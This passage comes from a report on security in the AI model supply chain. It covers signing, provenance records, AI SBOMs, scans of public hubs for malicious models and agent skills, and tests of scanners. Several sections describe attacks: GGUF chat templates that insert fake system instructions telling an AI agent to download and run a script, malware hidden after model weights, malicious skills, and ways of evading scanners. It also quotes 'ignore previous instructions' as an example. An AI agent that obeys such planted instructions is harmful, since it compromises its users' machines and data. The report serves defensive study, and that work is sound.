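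Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that attackers already exploit gaps in the model supply chain, and that hubs could make signing part of every upload. They see no need to wait for fast-changing tools to settle, because hubs can adopt signing without changes to machine-learning frameworks. To answer the objection that any solution would add too much overhead, they measured how long signing takes. On a server with 128 virtual processors, hashing and signing Llama-3.1-8B, a 30-gigabyte model, took about 1.5 seconds. Llama-3.1-405B, at 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, almost all of it for hashing, which slows sharply when a file is larger than the computer's memory. Checking a signature adds about 6 milliseconds to the hashing time.

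The measurements are a good answer to the objection about overhead. The case for urgency is less convincing, because signing would not have stopped some of the attacks that Meiklejohn and colleagues list. Attackers have uploaded malware and copies of well-known models from their own accounts, and they could have properly signed those files. The researchers accept that a signature does not show what a model does or how it was trained.

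Signatures also protect only the people who check them. The developers of OpenSSF's signing software recommend checking a model's signature when a publisher uploads the model, when an organisation selects it for deployment, and when another developer builds on it (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). Organisations still have to set up the check on downloaded models by hand, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). One exception is an add-on distributed by Red Hat that can verify a model before the program using it starts. Maruseac hopes that frameworks such as PyTorch will eventually refuse to load a model whose signature fails. Until then, the insurance team has to make the check part of its own routine.

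### Treating training as a build

A provenance record covers what happened before the signature. The most widely discussed format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for documenting software builds. Its records identify the builder and list the instructions, parameters, environment variables and dependency hashes, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Google (2023) proposed using SLSA and Sigstore for machine-learning models as well.

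Meiklejohn and colleagues adapt the idea by treating training as the build process. The training program corresponds to source code, the datasets to dependencies, and the finished model to the software that users download. A record for the insurance team's model might list the computing cluster that ran the training, the version of the training program (12), the three datasets with their hashes, and the resulting five files in the manifest.

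Such a record would let the team reject a model trained on a dataset it doesn't allow. It would help even more if a developer learned that one of the three datasets was poisoned, because a search of the records would find every model trained on it. OpenSSF plans to load such records into a program called GUAC, which maps the connections between artifacts.

The team's trust in the record should depend on who wrote it. For ordinary software, an independent build service can generate the record, so the programmer can't edit it. A company that trains a large model usually controls the training system, so it would be vouching for itself. Even an accurate record identifies the datasets only by name and hash, so it doesn't show whether they contain poisoned examples.

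Each further claim, such as a test score, needs its own signed statement, and OpenSSF's current format holds only one statement per file. A model that has gone through many stages could have a few weight files and dozens of statement files. OpenSSF is working on a format that combines the statements. As of July 2026, one proposal put each statement on its own line, but Maruseac points out that somebody could delete a line, which might let an attacker remove a bad test result.

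Deployers also need a way to act on these statements. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) outlines how organisations could enforce claims about training and release. It includes a plan for evaluating the idea but no results yet.

### The file people actually run

Outsiders can rarely repeat a large model's training, but they can repeat some later steps, such as quantization, which shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely. Storing about four bits per weight instead of 16 cuts a 140-gigabyte model to a little over 35 gigabytes. Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized file in the GGUF format, which usually comes from a third party.

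A developer's signature on a model's original weights doesn't cover a smaller file converted from them. The person who converts the model can sign the result, but a dishonest converter could sign a doctored file just as easily. To check the conversion, someone has to repeat it from the original weights and compare hashes.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained usable files. None of the 198 recorded everything the paper's test required for repeating the conversion exactly. The original weights and any calibration data appeared to be available for 148 of them, but all 198 lacked a full description of the software build that did the conversion, for which GGUF has no field.

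They then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. Using only what the model cards stated, they reproduced one. With two more details, they reproduced seven of the eight, byte for byte, on a common type of processor. The first was the precision used for each part of the model, which they could read from the published file. The second was a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Different rounding slightly changes the scales the program selects for groups of weights, which changes the bytes it writes.

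With the combined operation turned off, the two types of computer tested produced identical files in all four formats. The measured model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference within the margin of error.

Calibration was harder to reproduce. Some conversions use a file of statistics about which weights matter most, and when Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. Whoever does the conversion therefore has to publish that file and its hash too.

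These results suggest that a vetted repository could handle quantization the way Iron Bank handles containers. It could start from weights signed by the developer, convert them itself with a documented build, and publish everything needed to repeat the process. This would reveal tampering during conversion but not malicious weights from the developer, because a faithful conversion of those weights also reproduces exactly, even if they were designed to misbehave only after quantization.

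### What an SBOM for AI contains

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of experts from the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies, published a voluntary list of the minimum contents of a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI. The list has 50 fields in seven clusters.

| Cluster | Fields | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author, date and signature of the SBOM itself |
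| System level properties | 9 | Components, movement of data, intended use |
| Models | 13 | Producer, version, hash, training methods, licence |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Origin, content, hash, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software; link to a list of hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certifications, links to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Measures of robustness; uptime and speed |

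An entry in the datasets cluster is a claim by the SBOM's author. Suppose the entry for the insurance team's model lists a public collection of claims letters, with its hash and a description of it as free of personal data. The team can download the collection, check its hash and search the letters for names and addresses. But it can't confirm from the entry that the developer trained the model on this collection, or used no other data.

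CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in other countries, says that a signature lets recipients confirm they have the SBOM as its author created it, but that its accuracy and completeness need other checks. For ordinary software, CISA suggests tools that analyse the finished program and look for components missing from the list. A model's weights contain no comparable traces of each dataset that an inspector could simply read.

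The G7 agencies acknowledge that an SBOM for AI is not enough by itself, and advise connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. The SBOM would be most useful when a flaw is found in a listed component, because the insurance team could find out within minutes whether it was affected. An SBOM's author may also mark a model's hash as unknown if they have no access to the file, so readers can at least see what is missing.

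### Committing to training data

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a way for developers to make a stronger statement about their training data without publishing the data. The developer combines each training item with a random number, hashes the result, and places the hash in a Merkle tree. A function with a secret key determines each item's position. The developer publishes the top hash, which fixes the contents of the whole tree, and a public key for checking positions.

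If an author later asks whether a particular book is in the tree, the developer uses the secret key to compute the only position the book could occupy and a proof that this position is correct. The developer then proves that the book is there, or that the position is empty, without revealing any other items. In tests, building a tree of 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds.

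The proof covers only exact copies, so a version of the book with one extra space would count as a different item. A larger problem, which Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge, is that a developer could commit to one dataset and train on another. To rule this out, the developer would have to prove that the training run used the committed data. Cryptographers have built such proofs for smaller models, but none has yet worked for large models with a reasonable amount of computation. Alternatives include showing the data to a regulator or training on special hardware that signs a statement of what it processed.

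### Reading ancestry from the weights

A model's weights hold some evidence of its history that doesn't depend on its publisher's claims. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, usually changes most weights only slightly. A model trained from scratch starts from different random numbers and normally ends up with very different weights, even with the same architecture.

One simple test is to treat the corresponding weights of two models as long lists, *a* and *b*, and compute their cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). The result is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other. For two unrelated lists of a million random numbers centred on zero, it is typically within about 0.001 of zero, so a result of 0.99 would be very hard to explain by chance. Trained weights aren't purely random, and practical tools need more than this one number.

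Cisco has released the Model Provenance Kit, a tool that compares two models' architecture, tokenizers and weights to judge whether they share an origin. Cisco also uses it, along with comparisons of how models behave when they run, in a public catalogue of almost 900 open models. In announcing the catalogue, Cisco gave no error rates and said it does not guarantee that a listed model is safe.

Tracing a model's ancestry by comparing weights can show that a supposedly original model is a copy with an incompatible licence, or that it descends from a model with a known problem. It is much less useful for finding tampering, because a backdoored version of a respected model may have almost the same weights as the original, and the comparison would show only that the two are related.

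People can also disguise a copy. The order of the units within a layer of a neural network is arbitrary, so someone can shuffle them and rearrange the connecting weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. Comparing the copy's weights with the original's, position by position, would then show little resemblance. Someone who trains a new model on another model's answers may not copy any weights.

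### If the cryptography weakens

The guarantees that signatures and logs provide depend on nobody being able to forge a signature or construct two files with the same hash. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by the AI developer Anthropic in July 2026, reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's researchers found the attack with the help of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The attack did not affect any system in production.

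If a signature scheme used for models failed, a valid signature would no longer show who had approved a file. A repository that had kept its own copies could sign them again with a different scheme, provided it could show that they predated the failure. A team that had kept only the publisher's signature would have to ask the publisher for a new one.

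## Scans of public model hubs and tool marketplaces

Signatures and provenance records help a deployer trace where a file came from, but they don't show how common malicious files are on a public hub. Researchers have tried to count these files by scanning hundreds of thousands of models at a time, and recently millions. Their counts range from zero to several thousand per 100,000 models, mostly because the researchers looked for different things.

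### Malicious code in pickle and Keras files

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large scan of Hugging Face. The researchers built a scanner, MalHug, and ran it for over three months on a copy of the hub at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. By July 2024 it had covered 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, totalling 179.4 terabytes.

MalHug analyzes model files without running them. It converts a pickle's instructions into readable code, searches it for functions an attacker could use, and traces how data moves between them. Reading a computer's settings or contacting a website may be harmless, but a program that sends the settings to an unknown website is probably stealing them. Researchers then reviewed the suspicious code by hand.

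The researchers found 91 malicious models, or about 13 per 100,000. Of these, 76 used pickle-type files and 15 used custom Keras layers, which can contain code. Some were demonstrations by other researchers and did no direct harm, but the intention wasn't always obvious. One account published ten models labelled "for research use", with warnings not to download them. The models still connected to outside servers and gave whoever ran those servers control of the user's computer.

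The rate also depends on which repositories are counted. Of those scanned, 133,058 contained no model, only a description and a settings file, and excluding them raises the rate to about 16 per 100,000. The choice matters much more for datasets. Nine datasets had malicious loading scripts, one of which stole passwords saved in the Chrome browser. That is about 5 per 100,000 datasets, but about 137 per 100,000 among the 6,578 that had a loading script.

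### "Unsafe" findings

Scans that count models that could run code, whatever the code is for, produce much larger numbers. For example, Hugging Face labelled Python's `getattr` function unsafe because an attacker can use it to reach more dangerous functions, but programmers also use it routinely. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of it in models, none of them malicious.

The security company Protect AI has scanned models for Hugging Face since October 2024. Its *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and flagged 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each of those models had its own repository, about 3,700 per 100,000 repositories were flagged, nearly 300 times the MalHug rate.

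Protect AI's scanner flags any file that can run arbitrary code, regardless of intent, because attackers can disguise harmful code as something routine. This is a sensible way to warn users, but the number of flagged files is a poor measure of how many uploaders meant harm.

Protect AI's figures don't show a trend either, because the company added new tests and file formats between its 2024 and 2025 counts. In 2024 it found 3,354 models that could run arbitrary code among more than 400,000, or about 0.8 per cent. Hugging Face's own scans had not marked 1,347 of the 3,354 as unsafe. By April 2025 the share of flagged models was 3.7 per cent.

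According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, code inside a model's weights is not always malicious. JFrog, which supplies another of the site's scanners, explains in *Detecting Malicious AI Models* that Hugging Face can mark a model "Dangerous" when JFrog's scanner doesn't flag it as malicious, and that the reverse also happens. A warning on a model's page alone doesn't establish that anyone attacked the model. If the insurance team sees one, it should find out which file caused it or look for a version in safetensors.

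### A model that changed after publication

MalHug did not examine GGUF files, which Zhao and colleagues classed as secure based on what was known at the time. In November 2026 a project called Malspark found malicious GGUF files. Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. The scan included 572,184 chat templates, which the scanner read but did not run, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Düzgün found five malicious models, all in GGUF format, from two accounts.

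The larger campaign came from an account named Mir2k, which uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November. Each file had a malicious Windows program after the weights, in a part of the file that the usual software for running GGUF models never reads. The models worked normally, and their chat templates were clean.

On 26 November the account replaced both templates with new ones containing instructions for the model to begin every answer with a command. If a user ran the command, it would extract and start the hidden program. The program can steal saved passwords, record what the user types and watch through the webcam, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026).

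A check covers only the version inspected. Someone who inspected the template on 24 November and kept downloading the model by name would have received the harmful version two days later. A vetted repository that had saved and pinned the earlier version would have kept the clean template, but it would also have stored the hidden program.

More frequent checks alone would not have been enough. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that the site runs its malware scanner each time someone changes a repository, so the edit on 26 November should have triggered a new scan. But *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files when Düzgün tested them. One of the two copies of the program was compressed, which removed the patterns that scanners look for.

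KIberblick reports that, according to the site's documentation, the malware scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. One of the Mir2k models has 9 billion weights, which take up about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits each. The insurance team's four weight files, at 5 gigabytes each, would also be too large to scan.

A more specific check could have found the hidden program before the template changed. A GGUF file's header shows where the weights should end, so a scanner can look for anything after that point. Düzgün has released a free tool that does this and can also rebuild the file without the extra bytes, leaving the weights unchanged. Safetensors files can't hide a program this way, because the standard loader rejects a file whose arrays don't fill it exactly. But the format doesn't protect against a harmful template, which usually sits in a separate file beside the weights.

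The second account, timdedid, uploaded three identical copies of a small model and advertised them to security workers. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download a script and run it. The attack would work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

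By 27 November the five models had 2,428 downloads. Düzgün calls these victims in the headline but acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person can download a model several times. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the hidden program without the command that starts it, and even the later version did no damage unless someone ran the command. Nobody knows how many computers the campaigns infected.

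Hugging Face had disabled all five models by 29 November. A copy of one was still available that day on Ollama, another source of models for local use, where its page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick compared hashes and confirmed that the copy was the same file. Removing a model from a hub does not remove the copies other sites and users have made, so a vetted repository that had admitted one of the five would have had to find and withdraw it separately.

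Ten months earlier, a search of GGUF templates had found no attacks. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson examined the templates of about 157,000 models that were on Hugging Face in January 2026. Most of the templates were duplicates, which left about 50 to inspect. Hodgkinson concluded that template attacks were plausible but "currently unexploited". The search covered only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, where the templates are, so it could not have found a program hidden at the end.

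*Canary*, an anonymous and undated web page, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models. Twenty contained code that could run on a user's computer if the software loading the model had a certain flaw, and four secretly altered the model's answers. The page claims no false positives but describes its findings as prompts for review, not verdicts. Its count deserves less weight than Hodgkinson's or Düzgün's.

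### Comparing the rates

The table also includes the 2026 scan by Ali and Case, who ran each model. All 41 malicious models they found were among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, a rate of about 39 per 100,000.

| Scan | Sample | What counted | Found | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, to July 2024 | 705,991 models | Malicious code in pickle-type and Keras files, including demonstrations | 91 | 13 |
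| Protect AI, to April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | "Unsafe/suspicious" issues | 51,700 | 3,700 |
| Hodgkinson, January 2026 | 156,838 GGUF models | Malicious templates | 0 | 0 |
| Ali and Case, March to May 2026 | 105,000 newly uploaded models | Harmful actions when the model loaded or ran | 41 | 39 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 226,310 GGUF repositories | Harmful templates and hidden programs | 5 | 2 |

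All five malicious models were in GGUF format, so Düzgün's rate is based only on the number of GGUF repositories, which Faisal reports. Across all 3.27 million repositories, the rate would be about 0.15 per 100,000.

The scans behind the table's figures of 13, 39 and 2 covered different file formats and periods, so the figures don't show a rise followed by a fall. MalHug searched formats that can run code when loaded, while Düzgün's finds were in a format that MalHug skipped. Ali and Case examined six weeks of new uploads, but Düzgün counted what was online on one day, after Hugging Face and the uploaders had had years to delete older malware.

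Definitions affect the rates as much as dates do. Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 models as real-world malware, and counting just those two would cut their rate from 39 to about 2 per 100,000.

A few busy uploaders can also change a rate. One account uploaded ten of MalHug's 91 models, and two accounts uploaded all five of Düzgün's. Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected to appear soon. If it had put malware in them, Düzgün's count would have more than tripled without any new attacker.

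None of these rates measures the insurance team's own risk, because teams don't choose at random. A team that did pick ten models at random, at a rate of 39 per 100,000, would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of getting at least one malicious model. A model from a well-known developer is probably safer than an average upload, although an attacker who hijacked that developer's account could reach far more people.

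All the counts are minimums. Ali and Case used static scanners to help find eight malicious models in a check of 10,000. Their own tool had caught five of them. None of the five scans in the table searched the trained weights for backdoors.

Some harm on the hubs doesn't involve models, so a count of malicious model files could miss it entirely. For example, Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* that attackers have posted thousands of pages on the two sites that advertise fake game cheats and lead visitors to malware.

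### What an agent skill contains

Agent skills are harder to scan than model files because much of their important content is ordinary prose. A skill's instructions are in a file named SKILL.md, which often comes with scripts and other materials. *SkillProbe* (2026) explains that an agent loads a skill in stages and reads only the parts it needs for the task.

ClawHub, the largest public registry of skills, serves users of an agent program called OpenClaw. In March 2026 it held 48,682 skills by 17,130 authors, according to *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026). Only 44.3 per cent contained executable code, and the other 27,102 were written entirely in natural language.

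Suppose the insurance team installs a skill for reading scanned claims, and its instructions tell the agent to upload each scan to an outside service. The instruction is harmless if the service converts images to text and the team has agreed to use it, but it causes a data breach if the service belongs to a thief. A scanner that sees only the skill's folder may be unable to tell which is the case.

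*ASTELD* (2026) argues that conventional code scanners can't deal with this problem. Unit 42 also point out that a malicious skill doesn't need to exploit a software flaw, since the agent already has access to the user's files, commands and passwords. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) recommends that reviewers consider a skill's intent, what it discloses to the user, what authority it has and where it moves data.

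### Rogue skills on ClawHub

The security company Koi audited every skill on ClawHub in early 2026. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports that 341 of the 2,857 skills (11.9 per cent) were malicious and that a researcher validated each one. By 16 February, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones, about 7.7 per cent.

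These shares are far higher than any credible rate for malicious models, but Koi attributed 335 of the 341 malicious skills in the first count to one campaign. Without those 335, six malicious skills remain among 2,522, or 0.24 per cent.

In the campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc, a skill would claim to track cryptocurrency or summarise videos, and its documentation would tell the user to install a "prerequisite" first. The prerequisite was malware on another site, so a scanner that checked only the skill's own files might find no malicious program. For Windows users, the malware came in a password-protected archive, which automated scanners can't open. Two of the other six skills instead hid one harmful command among hundreds of lines of working code.

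Uploading so many skills took the attackers very little effort. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that a publisher needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. It also reports that by 5 February the security team Antiy CERT had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, including 677 to a single account. That total is higher than the one Koi reported eleven days later, so the two teams probably counted differently. The number of accounts is a better guide to how many attackers there were than the number of skills.

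Later audits have not settled how many skills are malicious. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports a scan of ClawHub and of the 100 most-used skills on another site, skills.sh. Its researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, counting republished copies separately. They say the count is incomplete because they lacked the time to review everything their detectors flagged.

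Surveys of security flaws give much larger numbers. *SkillProbe* cites an audit of 31,132 skills in which 26.1 per cent had at least one vulnerability. A vulnerability may result from carelessness rather than malice, so this figure is more comparable to Protect AI's "unsafe" count than to Koi's count of malicious skills.

### When most skills get a warning

ClawHub responded to the attacks by adding scanners, and now shows users the results. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) compares two of them on more than 83,000 skills. Nvidia's SkillSpector reported at least a low-risk finding for 91.4 per cent of skills, and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard for 55.2 per cent. SkillSpector reported high-risk findings for about half of all skills, and AI-Infra-Guard for 28 per cent. A warning that appears on half the registry gives users little help in choosing between skills.

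A small test suggests why the numbers are so high. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran SkillSpector, with its optional language-model review turned off, on 107 skills, plug-ins and sets of configuration files, including everything their own agents load. They read all 276 high or critical findings and found nothing malicious. Seven findings accurately described risky settings or habits, and the other 269 were false alarms. Some skills, for example, quoted "ignore previous instructions" to warn the agent against it, and the scanner treated the warning as an attack.

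Scanners also pass skills that they should stop. In November 2026, skills.sh listed a malicious skill with three independent security audits marked "PASS", according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). Constantin's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (2026) reports that a security firm had already got a harmless test skill past several scanners in June. Some attackers also hide instructions from reviewers, according to VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), which draws on an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills.

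As with the Mir2k models, attackers can wait until after publication to make a skill malicious. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes August 2026 research in which the security company Zenity Labs found attackers copying existing skills and adding malicious code later. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. That figure is even harder to interpret than the download counts for models, because, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, the attackers behind ClawHavoc inflated their download counts and ratings to rank their skills above legitimate ones.

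## Controlled tests of scanners for malicious model files

Running a scanner on files already known to be harmless or malicious gives two error rates. The miss rate is the share of malicious files that the scanner passes, which hub scans can't measure because their results leave out whatever the scanner missed. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless files that the scanner flags. Both rates matter, because a scanner that flagged every file would have a miss rate of zero but a false-alarm rate of 100%.

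### Lists of forbidden functions

A pickle file has to name the functions it calls, so a scanner can read the names without loading the model. PickleScan and ModelScan, two free tools that Hugging Face has built into its checks, compare the names with a list of functions that attackers often use.

These lists work better on model files than ordinary antivirus software does. In *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*, Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026) submitted five known malicious models to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with multiple antivirus programs, and none of its 64 scanners flagged any of them.

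Forbidden lists typically fail by missing a dangerous function that nobody has added to them. Python's libraries contain a vast number of functions, and some that look harmless call a dangerous one internally. The lists also cause false alarms, because the same function can be harmless or malicious depending on the data it receives. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues criticised the existing tools for mostly looking for particular names instead of analysing what the code did.

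### Lists of permitted functions

PyTorch's restricted loader permits only a fixed list of functions, so its typical error is to reject harmless models that need others. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickles, and found that 15.4 per cent had at least one model the loader would refuse. Some libraries avoid these rejections by switching the restriction off for their users.

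PickleBall, the tool that the paper introduces, is designed to fit the list to the model. It analyzes the source code of the library that produced the model to identify which functions and object types that library's models need, then writes a policy that permits only those. If a model calls for anything else, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and stops the program only if the model tries to use it.

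Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for research. PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models but failed to load 51 of the harmless ones (20.2 per cent). The restricted loader also blocked all 84 but refused 95 of the harmless models (37.7 per cent).

Of the 51 harmless models that PickleBall failed to load, 44 came from two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. They failed because their files refer to components by inconsistent names. PickleBall loaded 182 of the 189 harmless models outside those two versions, so the 20 per cent figure depends heavily on how many YOLO models were in the collection.

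How much these rejections matter also depends on who uses the tool. If a public hub wrongly refused a fifth of its pickle models, thousands of developers would complain. The insurance team needs only one model, so it could choose another or have somebody review the one that failed.

PickleBall typically adds less than 2 per cent to the loading time and takes about 14 seconds to write a policy for a library. But the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis would work. They acknowledge that someone might build an attack entirely out of permitted functions.

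### Watching what a model does

A program has to send the operating system a request, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or contact another computer. Runtime scanners record these calls. Attackers can disguise the code in a file in many ways, but a program that steals passwords still has to open the password file and send its contents somewhere.

ModelTracer, an early runtime scanner, flags a model that makes any of four system calls, such as the one that starts a new program. It raised no false alarms in the PickleBall test but missed 40 of the 84 malicious models, because it did not flag models that only read or wrote files.

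Nambiar and colleagues built DynaHug, a tool that learns what is normal instead of using a list. They loaded popular models made for the same task, counted their system calls, and trained a classifier to recognise the usual pattern. DynaHug flags a model as malicious if it departs too far from this pattern. For models that generate text, it caught 2,011 of 2,025 malicious files and wrongly flagged one of 2,025 harmless ones. The researchers had made all but 25 of the malicious files by inserting an attack into ordinary models.

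That accuracy didn't extend to other kinds of model. When Ali and Case ran DynaHug on PickleBall's collection, it flagged all 336 files, including the harmless ones. They attribute this to its training on text-generation models, since the collection also contains models for speech and images. DynaHug wasn't meant to be used this way, because its developers train a separate classifier for each task, but a repository that admitted an unusual model would have the same problem.

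MOAT monitors a model during loading, use and further training, and raises an alarm at any action not on the permitted list for that phase. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) reports no false alarms on 77,974 models from Hugging Face and no misses among 31 demonstration attacks. The evidence on false alarms is stronger than the evidence on misses, because 23 of the 31 attacks exploit just eight published flaws. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well MOAT would detect attacks that exploit undiscovered flaws.

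### How ModelShield works

Ali and Case's runtime scanner, ModelShield, supports 36 file formats. It identifies a file's format and the kind of input the model expects. It then loads the model in a separate process, with limits on memory and processor time, and runs it on made-up input such as a random image or a string of text.

ModelShield monitors a model in two ways at once. It wraps the framework's loading and running functions to track what the model is doing at each moment, and it records system calls from inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It links each call to the operation that caused it, including calls from any further processes the model starts. Simpler monitors have trouble picking out the relevant calls, because loading one PyTorch model can produce thousands of them, many of which come from the framework and have nothing to do with the file under test.

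ModelShield compares the recorded calls with 195 attack patterns, in classes such as information theft, remote control and ransomware. Most patterns describe a sequence of actions. For example, a model triggers an alarm if it reads a private key, then connects to an outside address and sends data over that connection, but not if it only reads the key. This reduces false alarms, but it also means that ModelShield ignores suspicious actions that don't complete a pattern.

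The patterns cover only attacks that somebody has thought of, so Ali and Case also gave the recordings from 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed to a language model, GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 found one model that ran an unexpected system command, and Ali and Case added a pattern for it. GPT-5.5 also raised false alarms, so a person had to check its findings.

### Nine tools on the same files

PickleBall's collection has become a common test, with results available for nine tools. ModelAudit, PickleScan and ModelScan inspect files without running them. Fickling does the same for pickles, and compares what they import with lists of trusted libraries.

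| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless files flagged or refused, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Forbidden list | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 75 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Static rules | 82 | 91 |
| Fickling | Permitted list | 2 | 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permitted list | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Permitted list for each library | 84 | 51 |
| ModelTracer | Runtime, forbidden system calls | 44 | 0 |
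| DynaHug | Runtime, learned normal behaviour | 84 | 252 |
| ModelShield | Runtime, patterns of attack | 47 | 0 |

Fickling did badly because it couldn't open PyTorch's archives and crashed on some instructions. All 16 of ModelScan's false alarms came from `getattr`, the routine function that also inflated the counts of "unsafe" models on Hugging Face.

ModelShield had no false alarms but missed 37 malicious files, more than most of the static tools. Twenty-three of those files ran without doing anything harmful, including 16 that only printed text and four that wrote files with names such as "YOUAREHACKED.txt". Another nine needed Windows or software packages that the test machine lacked, and ModelShield caught five of these once the researchers had installed the packages. Four had broken code or missing files, and the last contained no attack.

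Ali and Case point out that ModelShield recognised every harmful pattern it encountered. That is a reasonable defence of its classifier, but a vetted repository would still want to refuse most of these files, because somebody had put code in them that did not belong in a model, and the next version might do more than print a message. A permitted list suits this purpose better, because it rejects unexpected code whether or not it is harmful.

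False alarms matter more on a large hub than the table suggests, because malicious models are rare. Suppose 39 of 100,000 new models are malicious, the rate that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face. At the error rates in the table, ModelScan would catch about 35 of them and flag about 6,300 harmless models, so only about one alarm in 180 would be genuine. The proportion of genuine alarms was somewhat higher when Ali and Case ran four static scanners on 10,000 real models. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, and someone had to look through them all to find the eight that were malicious.

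### ModelShield's scan of 145,000 models

All 41 malicious models that ModelShield found in the spring of 2026 came from Hugging Face. It found none among 30,000 models from the Chinese hub ModelScope or 10,000 from Kaggle. Nineteen of the 41 became active only when the model ran, so a scanner such as DynaHug, which stops after loading, would have missed them. DynaHug also handles only PyTorch files, so with both limits it could have covered just five of the 41.

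One of the two models that Ali and Case call real-world malware gave its uploader remote control of the user's computer. It had been on Hugging Face for three days, with 108 downloads, and none of the site's scanners had flagged it. Comparing the expected and actual file sizes would have exposed it, because the page described a language model that would need about 300 megabytes of weights and the weight file was only 10.2 kilobytes.

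Ali and Case then ran four static scanners on the 41 models. They also tried all five tools on 29 variants of published attacks designed to get past scanners.

| Scanner | Caught, of ModelShield's 41 | Caught, of 29 evasion variants | Median time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 9 | 2.3 seconds |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 14 | 0.07 seconds |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 18 | 0.06 seconds |
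| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 19 | 2.5 seconds |
| ModelShield | 41 | 29 | 12.3 seconds |

The comparison on the 41 models favours ModelShield because ModelShield found them, so the sample excludes any malicious model that PickleScan recognised and ModelShield missed. The check of 10,000 models is fairer, because the static scanners chose the candidates. ModelShield missed three of the eight malicious models in that check. Two crashed before their code could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing with it. This check favours the static scanners, because it leaves out any attack that all four of them missed. Eight malicious models are also too few to give a precise detection rate.

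The 29 variants also favor a runtime scanner. Fifteen vary the function called, ten vary how the file is packaged, and four misuse operations built into the TensorFlow framework. The researchers made every sample in the first two groups try to read a private key, so that there would be something to observe. The test shows that disguising the file doesn't hide what the code does when it runs, but it doesn't cover code that waits before acting.

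ModelShield is fast enough for a hub. Nine in ten scans finished within 35.5 seconds, and one copy of the program could process about 4,900 models a day. At that rate, a hundred copies could process all 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face in about a week, if each repository held one model. But the researchers limited files to 5 gigabytes, which excludes many large language models because their files are larger.

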